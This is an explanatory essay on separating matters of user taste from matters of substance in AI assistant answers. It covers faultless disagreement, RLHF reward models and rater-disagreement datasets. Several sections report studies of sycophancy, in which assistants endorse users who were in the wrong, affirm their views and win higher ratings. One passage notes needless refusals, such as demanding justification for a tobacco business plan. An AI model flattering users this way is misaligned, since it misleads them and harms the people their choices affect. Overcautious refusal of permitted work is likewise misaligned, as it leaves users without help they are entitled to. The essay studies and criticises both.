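# Which parts of an AI assistant's helpfulness are matters of user taste

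## What does it mean for part of an answer to be a matter of taste?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Developers train them partly by having people compare answers, then making the assistant more likely to give the sort of answer people chose. The quality developers hope to capture this way is usually called "helpfulness". Someone comparing two answers reacts to their tone, length and layout, and also to whether they are true and give sound advice. For some of these qualities, the better answer is whichever one the person prefers, but a person can also prefer an answer that is false or gives bad advice.

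Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much of a painkiller a child can safely have in a day. The assistant replies with a long bulleted list covering the dose by body weight, the gap between doses, the daily maximum, and some warning signs. The parent hates bullets and would have preferred two plain sentences. Nobody can correct the parent about that, even with a survey showing that most people like bullets. But if the list puts the daily maximum at twice the figure on the packet, the dose is wrong even if the parent likes and trusts the answer.

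The user's approval settles whether a *taste component* of an answer is good, but it is only fallible evidence that a *substance component* is good. A rough test is whether anything could still make that part of the answer bad if the user approved of it and never changed their mind. The dose clearly could still be bad, but leaving out bullets for a user who dislikes them could not.

The test applies only to the preference itself. The parent can't be wrong about disliking lists, but "Lists make the dose harder to find" is a claim about how people read, and the parent could be wrong about that. Style (the observable features of presentation, such as layout and length) is therefore not the same as taste, and some components are only partly matters of taste.

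### Disagreement without error

Philosophers call a difference over something like bullet points a faultless disagreement. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines this as a case where one thinker believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the work and have thought about it, and Kölbel suggests that for each of them, changing her mind might itself be a mistake. He contrasts this with a dispute about how many people are in a room. There, people take the disagreement as a sign that somebody has miscounted, and they look again if they care about the answer, but nobody looks for a mistake in the same way when people disagree about whether sardines are tasty.

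Kölbel himself sets out a short proof that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose two people disagree about whether bulleted lists are nicer than paragraphs. If lists are nicer, the person who denies it believes something untrue. If they aren't, the person who affirms it believes something untrue. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so either way one of them has made a mistake.

Anyone who accepts the proof has to say that when two people disagree about sardines, one of them is wrong, even if both are fully informed and reason flawlessly. Kölbel finds this puzzling and instead amends the premise about mistakes to say that it is a mistake to believe what is not true from one's *own* perspective. Perspectives can differ over sardines, but the rules of correct belief don't allow them to differ on objective matters, such as the number of chairs in a room.

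A rival view avoids the proof more simply, by treating "lists are nicer" as short for "I prefer lists". The two people are then each describing their own preferences, so they don't contradict each other. Kölbel thinks this loses a real distinction between preferring something and believing it is better. Someone who prefers Matisse to Picasso on Monday, but changes her mind after looking at paintings on Tuesday, can say that her opinion on Monday was false, even though it was true on Monday that she preferred Matisse.

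Which of these two views is right makes little difference when sorting the parts of an assistant's answer. The sorting requires only that neither party to a disagreement about taste has made a mistake, and this is true on both views.

Kölbel doesn't claim that every dispute about taste is faultless, though. One of his characters judges Grace Kelly prettier than Mai Zetterling after forgetting what Zetterling looked like, and he might correct his judgment if he saw a photograph. Similarly, a user who rejects a list layout after glancing at the first line hasn't really judged it yet. A user's approval settles a matter of taste only if the user has read the answer.

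### Whose approval counts

Kölbel also explains why taste should be personal. Thinking that sardines are tasty has practical consequences, such as being inclined to eat them, and whether those consequences are appropriate depends on the individual's constitution. He says it would be crazy to demand that everyone agree. Similarly, the user who asked is the one who has to read and use an assistant's answer, so only that user's approval settles the matters of taste in it.

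The judgments used to train AI assistants often come from people other than the users. Raters typically work for pay and compare answers to questions that somebody else asked. Peter Lasersohn, whose work on words like "tasty" and "fun" is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism, observed that people usually apply such words from their own standpoint but sometimes from another person's, as a bored parent does when calling a puppet show fun. A rater who picks the answer she likes accurately reports her own taste, but the user's taste is the one that matters. A rater who tries to pick the answer the user would like is making a prediction, which can be wrong. In both cases, the rater's approval is only evidence of what users like, and its quality depends on how closely raters resemble users or how well they understand them.

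*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of labelers, and that the instructions, the paid setting and the identity of the people giving the instructions had all influenced those preferences. The researchers' own preferences also had an influence, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They did not claim that the labelers, the researchers or OpenAI's customers were the right source of preferences.

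Another option is to ask the users. Some applications show a user two answers to choose between, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. This is hard to improve on for matters of taste. For matters of substance, it may well be worse than asking a stranger, because people who ask about a dose generally don't know it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method, Lambert (2025) mentions a related open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman: should the person who wrote the prompt also judge the answers? The worry is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The parent is a better judge of layout than a pharmacist, but will rate an answer that flatters their guess about the dose more highly than the pharmacist would.

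### From ratings to a score

The usual method for learning from ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect preference pairs (two answers to the same prompt, with a judgment of which is better) and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

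Lambert thinks this kind of training is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. An early model's answer is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a quiet, dark room. The richer answer has a title, a stated goal, numbered tips for tonight and a bulleted list of daily habits, and it ends with a rule of thumb. Much of the advice is the same in both.

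A preference pair holds very little information about why the rater chose one answer over the other. Raters may record how strongly they prefer an answer, say on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers often reduce this to a plain A or B before training. If a rater picked the bulleted answer about the painkiller, the record doesn't show whether they chose it for the bullets or the dose. The dose could also be wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect, and the rater may have preferred it only because it was less incorrect than the other.

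The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each prompt and answer. Developers most often train it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

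The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. A score reflects how well an answer does with raters compared with other answers, for whatever reasons the raters have. A single score therefore can't be read as a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that, in particular, it is not the probability that the answer is correct.

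### One score for everyone

The formula gives each answer a single score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference-training methods, formally states the assumption that there is a single reward function and that the difference between two answers' rewards determines how likely people are to choose one over the other. The survey then lists ways people violate this assumption. Their preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, when a different attribute decides each comparison. No three scores can reproduce that pattern. Raters also differ from one another. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), which uses the formula as a baseline for combining human judgments, says it treats all annotators as identical and every comparison as an independent sample from the same distribution. On that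 view, a rater who disagrees with the majority has made a random error. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) makes the same criticism of standard RLHF, which it says implicitly treats conflicting feedback from different people as a noisy estimate of one true preference.

Suppose 100 raters compare a bulleted answer with a plain one that has the same content, and 60 choose the bullets. For this pair alone, the reward model's training loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing bullets equals the observed share, so the gap between the two answers' scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model would be the same whether every rater slightly preferred bullets and picked them six times in ten, or 60 raters loved bullets and 40 couldn't stand them. Because the next step of training rewards the assistant for high scores, it will tend to use bullets for everybody, including,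 in the second case, the 40 who can't stand them.

An even split in preferences causes a different problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model averages the two signals and scores the responses about equally, which satisfies neither user. Collecting more votes of the same kind may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among differing raters, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Researchers have tried to address this with reward models that keep disagreement visible.

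### The same split, two different jobs

It is reasonable to treat disagreement about the dose as noise. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the right figure, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time, so collecting more votes corrects for individual errors. (Real raters' errors are often not independent, since one fluent wrong answer can fool most of them, and it is more sensible to look the dose up.) Whether to use bullets has no right answer for the votes to converge on, so collecting more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the 60-40 split.

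*Aggregate-then-Calibrate* describes CrowdBT, a variant that tries to improve the formula by estimating how reliable each rater is and giving inconsistent raters less weight. That is a good way to handle careless raters when the question is what dose is safe, but for layout it risks discounting people because they like something unusual.

*Disagreement Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that a faultless disagreement, in which neither side is mistaken, never rationally requires either side to revise its view. This fits the two cases. A rater who learns that 40% of careful colleagues read the dosage table differently has a reason to check it again, whereas learning that 40% of people dislike bullets gives the rater information about other people's preferences but no reason to start disliking bullets.

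When people disagree about the dose, somebody has to find out which figure is right, and the assistant should then give that figure to everyone, including the people who voted against it. When they disagree about the bullets, the developer has two groups to serve. Giving everyone the majority's layout fails the minority needlessly, because giving them the layout they prefer would not have made the answer worse for anyone else.

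Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, similarly distinguish disagreement that is noise, which researchers should resolve, from disagreement that is signal, which they should preserve. They warn against forcing agreement where people legitimately differ, and cite UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by level of violence. In trying to get their raters to agree, the researchers ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll also caution that subjective tasks still contain ordinary noise from tired raters and unclear instructions. Their distinction isn't quite the same as the one between substance and taste. They count identifying sexist language as a task where disagreement is signal, because people draw on their own experience and beliefs to do it, but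 people who draw on experience can still be wrong.

A 60–40 split over the dose looks the same in the vote counts as a 60–40 split over the bullets. Someone therefore has to work out what kind of component the raters disagree about before deciding what to do about the disagreement.

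## Which parts of an answer are taste and which are not?

A dose and a bulleted list are easy to classify as taste or not taste. Length, hedging and praise are harder, so it helps to use more than one test. Each of the three tests below applies to one component while the rest of the answer stays the same.

### Three tests

The approval test extends the earlier rough test from one user to all users. A component is not a matter of taste if every user could approve of it and the answer could still be bad. This is true of the doubled dose but not of the bullets, so only the bullets are a matter of taste.

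The facts test is whether the user would withdraw approval after learning more facts. A parent who checks the packet will stop approving of the dose but won't feel differently about the bullet points. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this test. In it, 200 people shopped for a product with a required feature, such as 8K resolution. They couldn't see the products' features, so they had to rely on a chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

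The researchers had trained one chatbot to please simulated customers straight after the conversation, and its average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. They had trained another to please simulated customers who had also seen a likely outcome, and its rating barely changed (3.69, then 3.71). The conversations didn't change between the two ratings, so tone and layout can't explain the fall. However, the shopping was only an exercise, and participants were looking for a feature the researchers had chosen.

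The facts test concerns what users would do if they learned the facts. The approval test still matters because many users never learn them, and some would keep a false belief even if they did.

The third-party test asks whether anyone besides the user bears the consequences of an answer. When a parent asks about a painkiller for their child, for example, the child is the one who takes it. The test can also apply to style. Someone who asks for a eulogy may love the jokes in it, but the mourners will hear them too, so the user's approval is partly a prediction of how other people will react. There may be no correct number of jokes, but the mourners' approval counts as well as the user's.

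If the answer to all three questions is no, the component is a matter of taste.

| Component | Sort | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | Taste | A user who finds a brisk tone unpleasant can't be wrong about that. |
| Warmth | Taste | Some people want comfort and others find it cloying. |
| Formality | Taste | Either register can carry the same content. If the user will send the text to someone else, that reader's taste counts too. |
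| Layout | Taste, if the reader can find and follow the content equally well either way | Liking lists is a preference, but whether a list hides the dose is a question about reading. |
| Humour and literary style | Taste | Nobody can show a user who laughed that the joke wasn't funny to them. |
| Factual correctness | Substance | A false statement stays false however many people like it. |
| Completeness | Substance | Users can't miss a warning they have never heard of. |
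| Working code | Substance | The program can fail after the user has approved it. |
| Sound advice | Substance | It depends on what is likely to happen to people who follow it. |
| Calibrated confidence | Substance | Claims made with 80% confidence should turn out right about 80% of the time, and anyone can count. |
| Length | Mixed | Reading time is the user's to spend, but a short answer can omit something they need. |
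| Technical level | Mixed | What the user can follow is a fact about the user. |
| Hedging | Mixed | "Probably" is a manner of speaking and also a claim about certainty. |
| Flattery | Mixed | Praise is tone until it changes the verdict. |

An answer can have some parts that are matters of taste and others that aren't, whether the question has one correct answer or many. The capital of Peru is a matter of fact, but the assistant can give it in a word or a paragraph. A request for a week of dinner ideas has thousands of good answers, but a peanut curry isn't one of them if the user has mentioned a peanut allergy. Still, the distinction between the two kinds of question seems to reflect a real difference. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sorted 150 pairs of answers roughly by whether the prompt had one correct answer or several. Three annotators then estimated how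 many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with those estimates where there was one correct answer and 0.57 where there were several, although the sample is small.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, also sorts behaviours into levels. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users can change tone and style without asking outright. In an example from an earlier edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity change only on an explicit instruction, and users can't change the hard rules at all. In a later edition, OpenAI (2025) promised that personalization in ChatGPT would never override anything above the level that covers tone and style. This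 sorting is similar to the one in the table, but it determines who may change a behaviour rather than what makes the behaviour good. For example, a user can instruct the model to argue that the earth is flat, but the instruction doesn't make the claim true.

### Components that are partly taste

Users can decide how much time to spend reading an answer. But an answer that leaves out a needed warning is worse, even if the user is glad it's short. One way to separate taste from the rest is to decide first what the reader needs to know, then let the user choose among answers that include it. If a parent asks how much painkiller to give a child, that might be the dose, the gap between doses, the daily maximum, and a warning not to combine it with another medicine containing the same ingredient, which all fit into two or three sentences. A parent who wants only a number is asking the assistant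 to leave out information that protects the child.

The right technical level depends mostly on what the user already knows. A nurse can use a dose given in milligrams per kilogram, while a parent may need it in spoonfuls. Users can misjudge which level they need, because it is easy to think you have understood an explanation when you haven't. If a parent says the answer was clear but can't work out the dose for a 14-kilogram child, the answer was too technical. Taste still plays some part, because many experts who could follow the technical version would still prefer the plain one.

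How an assistant words its uncertainty is a matter of taste, but how much uncertainty it expresses is not. For a user who hates caveats, it can replace a paragraph of them with "about 70% likely", but "definitely" would be a different claim. Reassurance works the same way. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the invented example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One reply lists depression, diabetes and even a brain tumour as possibilities, and sends the user to a doctor. Another says the user is certainly healthy and just needs to relax and sleep. A rater's choice between them depends on how they rank accuracy, referral to experts and calming the patient. That ranking is more than a preference for gentle or blunt replies, because nobody could know from those symptoms that the user is healthy. The assistant can be as gentle as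 the user likes without claiming to know that they are well.

Flattery is usually harmless when it affects only the tone of an answer, such as "What a thoughtful question" said to a user who enjoys it. But "You were right not to tell her" is a judgment about what happened, and it also affects the person who wasn't told.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied flattery of the second sort in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from people the forum had voted to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they weren't at fault in 51% of cases. A forum vote doesn't prove fault, and the researchers say their human responses probably reflect American norms. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either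 endorsed users' actions or didn't. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing AI came away about one point more convinced they were in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality.

In a companion experiment with written scenarios, the researchers varied whether the AI sounded human or machine-like, and the effects of endorsement held in both styles. So the problem seems to be the AI's verdict rather than its style. A practical check is whether the assistant would have reached the same verdict if the other person had told the same story.

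### Ambiguity and refusals

Raters can also disagree for reasons other than taste, even when none of them has made a factual error. Suppose the parent writes only "What's the most she can have?" One rater pictures a toddler and prefers the answer with the lower dose, while another pictures a teenager and prefers the higher one. They would probably agree if they knew who "she" was, which is a fact missing from the prompt. OpenAI similarly points out that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. The sensible response is to ask, or to state the assumption in the answer. Recording the disagreement as a difference in taste would train a reward model to treat the size of the dose as a user preference.

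Whether to refuse a request is not a matter of taste when the answer could harm other people. Someone who wants help making a bomb will dislike being refused, but that isn't evidence that the refusal was a mistake. OpenAI contrasts this request with one from a user who asks the model to roast them. The model should generally comply, despite a default against abuse, and the obvious difference is that the insults are aimed at the person who asked for them. Whether a refusal is curt or apologetic is still a matter of taste. Refusing more often isn't always better, though. OpenAI gives an example of a bad response in which the model demands an ethical justification from a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company.

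### What happens to people who take the advice

Advice combines a goal with a prediction. If someone asks whether to take a better-paid job with longer hours, how much they value money relative to free time is up to them, but they could easily be wrong about whether the job would leave them any free weekends. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that an assistant risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, even if it means well. Users can say straight away whether they liked a piece of advice, but they usually find out whether it was sound only after acting on it.

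*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with about 60% in the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. People seemed no more cautious when the stakes were high, following more than 60% of the advice that an automated grader had put in the high-stakes categories.

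The personal advice did not measurably improve well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Well-being was slightly lower in the advice group right after the conversation, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Participants who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who didn't, but the same was true of suggestions about hobbies. The trial has important limits, because it relied on people's own reports of what they had done, every group talked to a chatbot, and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies. Well-being is also a rough measure of whether advice is sound, since good advice to see a doctor or end a relationship could make the next three weeks worse.

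Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied repeated advice in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people to an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. The three AIs had identical instructions on tone and formatting. Participants with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. People with the affirming AI found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and had stronger intentions to act on the advice than people with the neutral AI. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

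In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three AIs without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Someone who enjoys feeling understood isn't mistaken about the enjoyment, but a developer would be wrong to treat their choice of AI as an endorsement of its advice.

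Ratings from ordinary use also suggest that approval depends on what users have found out. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the assistant. They gave one much less often when they had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted, and these conversations often included signs of regret. The evidence is observational, and the automated classifier that labelled the conversations makes mistakes. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common kind of severe risk appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

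Some results are more favourable to AI advice. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, in which students had small improvements in positive mood, loneliness and belonging. Those improvements may not carry over to general-purpose assistants. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, describes a study by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues that didn't rely on users' approval. A thousand adults wrote their own prompts asking GPT-5.2, GPT 5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash about spending and investing, and the researchers simulated the results of following the advice from age 22 to 89. The advice generally encouraged saving and diversified investment, but it recommended cutting spending too sharply after a job loss, even for people with savings.

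The simulation also showed that the models advised people with less financial knowledge to hold fewer shares, which would have left them with roughly $50,000 less at age 60. No user could have seen this problem in their own answer. Simplifying the explanation for a novice is a good way to adapt, but changing the recommendation needs a separate reason, such as a difference in the novice's income or goals.

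### Two objections

Someone might object that a good answer is always just one that users would approve of if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through. A parent who knew those facts would reject the wrong dose. On this view, the dose and the bullets are both matters of approval, and they differ only in how much the user has to find out first.

This objection may well be right for some advice about how to live, where it is hard to name a standard beyond what the person would endorse after thinking it through and seeing how things went. It seems wrong about the dose. The informed parent rejects the dose because it would harm the child, and it would harm the child even if the parent never found out. A dislike of bullets has no similar fact behind it. Even if the objection succeeded, ordinary ratings would be no more trustworthy, because people usually give them before they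 know how things turned out. A fully informed user can also approve of something that is bad for other people, as a fraudster would approve of a convincing phishing email.

The other objection is that every style affects understanding, so nothing is purely a matter of taste. Layout changes what people notice, and a confident tone may change what they believe. Warmth also has effects. The 2025 paper *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* compared AI that sought a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI put people in a slightly better mood, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and their longer-term psychosocial health didn't improve.

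The objection is right that features such as layout aren't always a matter of taste. But developers can measure how much a particular choice matters by testing what readers understand. They could show some parents the list and others the paragraph, then ask each parent for the most their child can have today. If both groups answer equally well, users can choose the layout they prefer. If the parents who read the list make more mistakes, a parent who likes lists should at least know that.

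## Where do raters disagree most?

To measure how often people disagree about each component of an answer, researchers need datasets in which several raters judged the same answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took two such datasets and tried to work out why raters had chosen differently.

### How often raters disagree

The first dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 preference pairs (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Two crowdworkers and two subject experts judged each pair (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025). Each rater either called a tie or picked the better answer and said whether it was significantly or slightly better.

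The chip company Nvidia collected the other dataset, HelpSteer2. Three to five raters scored both answers in each pair for overall helpfulness on a five-point scale, instead of choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues inferred a preference from the difference between the two scores. They treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

The researchers counted a pair of answers as having diverging preferences if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 met this definition. Raters on both sides had significant preferences in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

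With more raters, it is more likely that at least one will dissent, so the gap between 39% and 24% doesn't mean that MultiPref's raters had more varied tastes. If each rater independently had a 10% chance of choosing the less popular answer, three raters would split 27% of the time and four would split 34% of the time. The methods of recording preferences also differ, and HelpSteer2 has more strong clashes despite having fewer clashes overall.

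### The causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed about the causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
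| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one of which brings in the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
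| Errors | An answer that recommends the wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal over safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over capability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of objecting to a prejudiced question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |

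Raters' disagreement over a pair of answers can have several causes. If one answer is a long list and the other a short paragraph, raters may disagree about both length and layout. The percentages add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2, so the average pair has about 1.6 causes. The rows for length, layout, aesthetic taste and complexity therefore can't be added up to get the total share of disagreements about style. For HelpSteer2, they add up to 108%.

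Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, but length is partly a matter of taste and partly one of substance. The short answer about the necklace, for example, begins by saying that the choice depends on personal preference. A rater who chose the long answer may enjoy more detail, or may have thought the short one didn't give the user enough to decide with, and the verbosity label covers both reasons. Format and aesthetic taste are closer to pure taste, and errors are a matter of substance.

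The rows about refusals depend heavily on the prompts in each dataset. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic collected to train models to be harmless. Over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. That is probably why disagreements about safety refusals appear in only one of the two columns.

The samples are also small. Even if each percentage came from 100 pairs, 38% would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. Verbosity's lead in MultiPref is probably real, but the difference between 14% and 24% for errors could easily be due to chance.

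### How well the coders agreed

Two people labelling causes will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually report a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two coders agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6, because their agreement is 30 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50.

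Zhang and colleagues' coders had a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where two coders matched only if they gave a pair exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, which the team set up to give partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. So the coders mostly saw similar things in the same pair, but another team could come up with noticeably different percentages. The coders were also inferring other people's reasons. If an error was subtle enough for a rater to miss, a coder could have missed it too, so the true share of disagreements involving errors may be higher than the table shows.

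Another problem is that the table covers only pairs on which raters disagreed, so it doesn't show how likely each feature is to divide raters when it is present. Suppose that in 100 pairs, 80 have answers of noticeably different length, and this divides raters in 15 of them. Ten pairs contain an error, and this divides raters in five. Differences in length would then account for three times as many disagreements as errors, but an error would be more likely to divide raters when there was one (50% of the time, against 19% for a difference in length). To measure this likelihood, researchers would also have to label the pairs on which raters agreed.

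### Agreement on each attribute

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) offers another kind of evidence, because its raters also scored each answer from 0 to 4 on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The paper measures agreement with a weighted version of kappa that penalises the square of the gap between two scores, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. It reports agreement at the start of data collection, after improvements to the process, and after a last round of filtering.

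| Attribute | Initial ratings | After improvements | After final filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |

The verbosity and complexity scores describe how an answer is written, not whether anybody liked it. Raters were instructed to place each answer on a scale from succinct to verbose, given what the prompt asked for, and on another from language a child could follow to language only an expert would use. In one of Nvidia's examples, the prompt is whether a paragraph contains religious comments. "No" gets 0 for verbosity, and a full sentence saying the same thing gets 2. Two raters could agree on those numbers and still prefer different answers. The low kappa for verbosity therefore shows disagreement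 about how wordy an answer was, and is very weak evidence that people agree about substance but have different tastes in style.

Kappa also falls when raters give most answers similar scores. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user's preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was zero, because two people who accept that many pairs will agree at that rate even if neither reads them.

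Coherence in HelpSteer2 showed a similar but less extreme pattern. The average score was 3.64 out of 4, so there was little variation for raters to agree about. The standard deviation was 0.65, about half the 1.27 for correctness.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how far apart two raters typically were. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the average squared gap between raters, divided by the average squared gap that chance would produce. If both raters' scores have the same standard deviation, σ, the chance figure is 2σ², so:

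typical gap = σ × √(2 × (1 − κ))

This gives a gap between raters of about 0.82 points for correctness, 0.72 for verbosity, 0.75 for complexity and 0.69 for coherence. The published spreads may describe scores that Nvidia had already averaged over raters, in which case all four gaps would be somewhat larger and more similar in size. Either way, raters agreed no more closely on correctness than on verbosity. Their correctness scores have a higher kappa because the answers differed much more in correctness, so a gap of the same size matters less when telling a good answer from a bad one.

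### Raters also disagree about correctness

The disagreement about correctness is easier to see in the individual ratings that Nvidia left out of its published dataset. Zhang and colleagues released these ratings, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses them while developing a reward model that predicts a spread of scores.

At least two raters gave scores two or more points apart for 41.99% of answers on correctness and 43.49% on helpfulness. Scores fell into separate groups with a gap between them for 27.79% of answers on correctness and 28.20% on helpfulness. About 24% of answers received both low and high scores for each attribute.

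The researchers suggest that this sort of clustering is stronger for subjective attributes. They base this partly on MultiPref, where raters took opposite sides on overall preference in 45.64% of pairs but agreed completely about harmlessness in 87.11%. Correctness doesn't fit that explanation well, since it is less subjective than overall helpfulness and raters disagreed about it almost as often. The agreement on harmlessness may also be less meaningful than it looks, because raters have nothing to disagree about when neither answer contains anything harmful, as could easily happen with a question about necklaces.

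There are several possible reasons why correctness looks so contentious here and so uncontroversial in Nvidia's own figures.

One is filtering. If the first three raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, Nvidia brought in two more raters and kept only the three ratings that agreed most. The company that supplied the raters removed those who consistently disagreed with others. Nvidia then dropped about 10% of the samples, whose remaining helpfulness scores were still more than two points apart. Together, Nvidia and the supplier threw out about half of all the ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may have come from individual preferences rather than misunderstandings.

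The filters selected for agreement about helpfulness. Because helpfulness correlated strongly with correctness (0.943), they also removed many disagreements about correctness. The final round raised kappa by 0.078 for correctness but by only 0.012 for verbosity. Filtering widened the difference, but correctness already had a higher kappa than verbosity in the initial ratings.

Errors can also be hard to spot. Suppose an answer includes an invented court case. A rater who believes the case is real might give the answer 4 for correctness, while one who looks it up might give it 1. This would produce the separate groups of scores that *Diffusion Reward Models* reports. Nvidia's guidelines included an "unsure" option for raters who couldn't verify key information.

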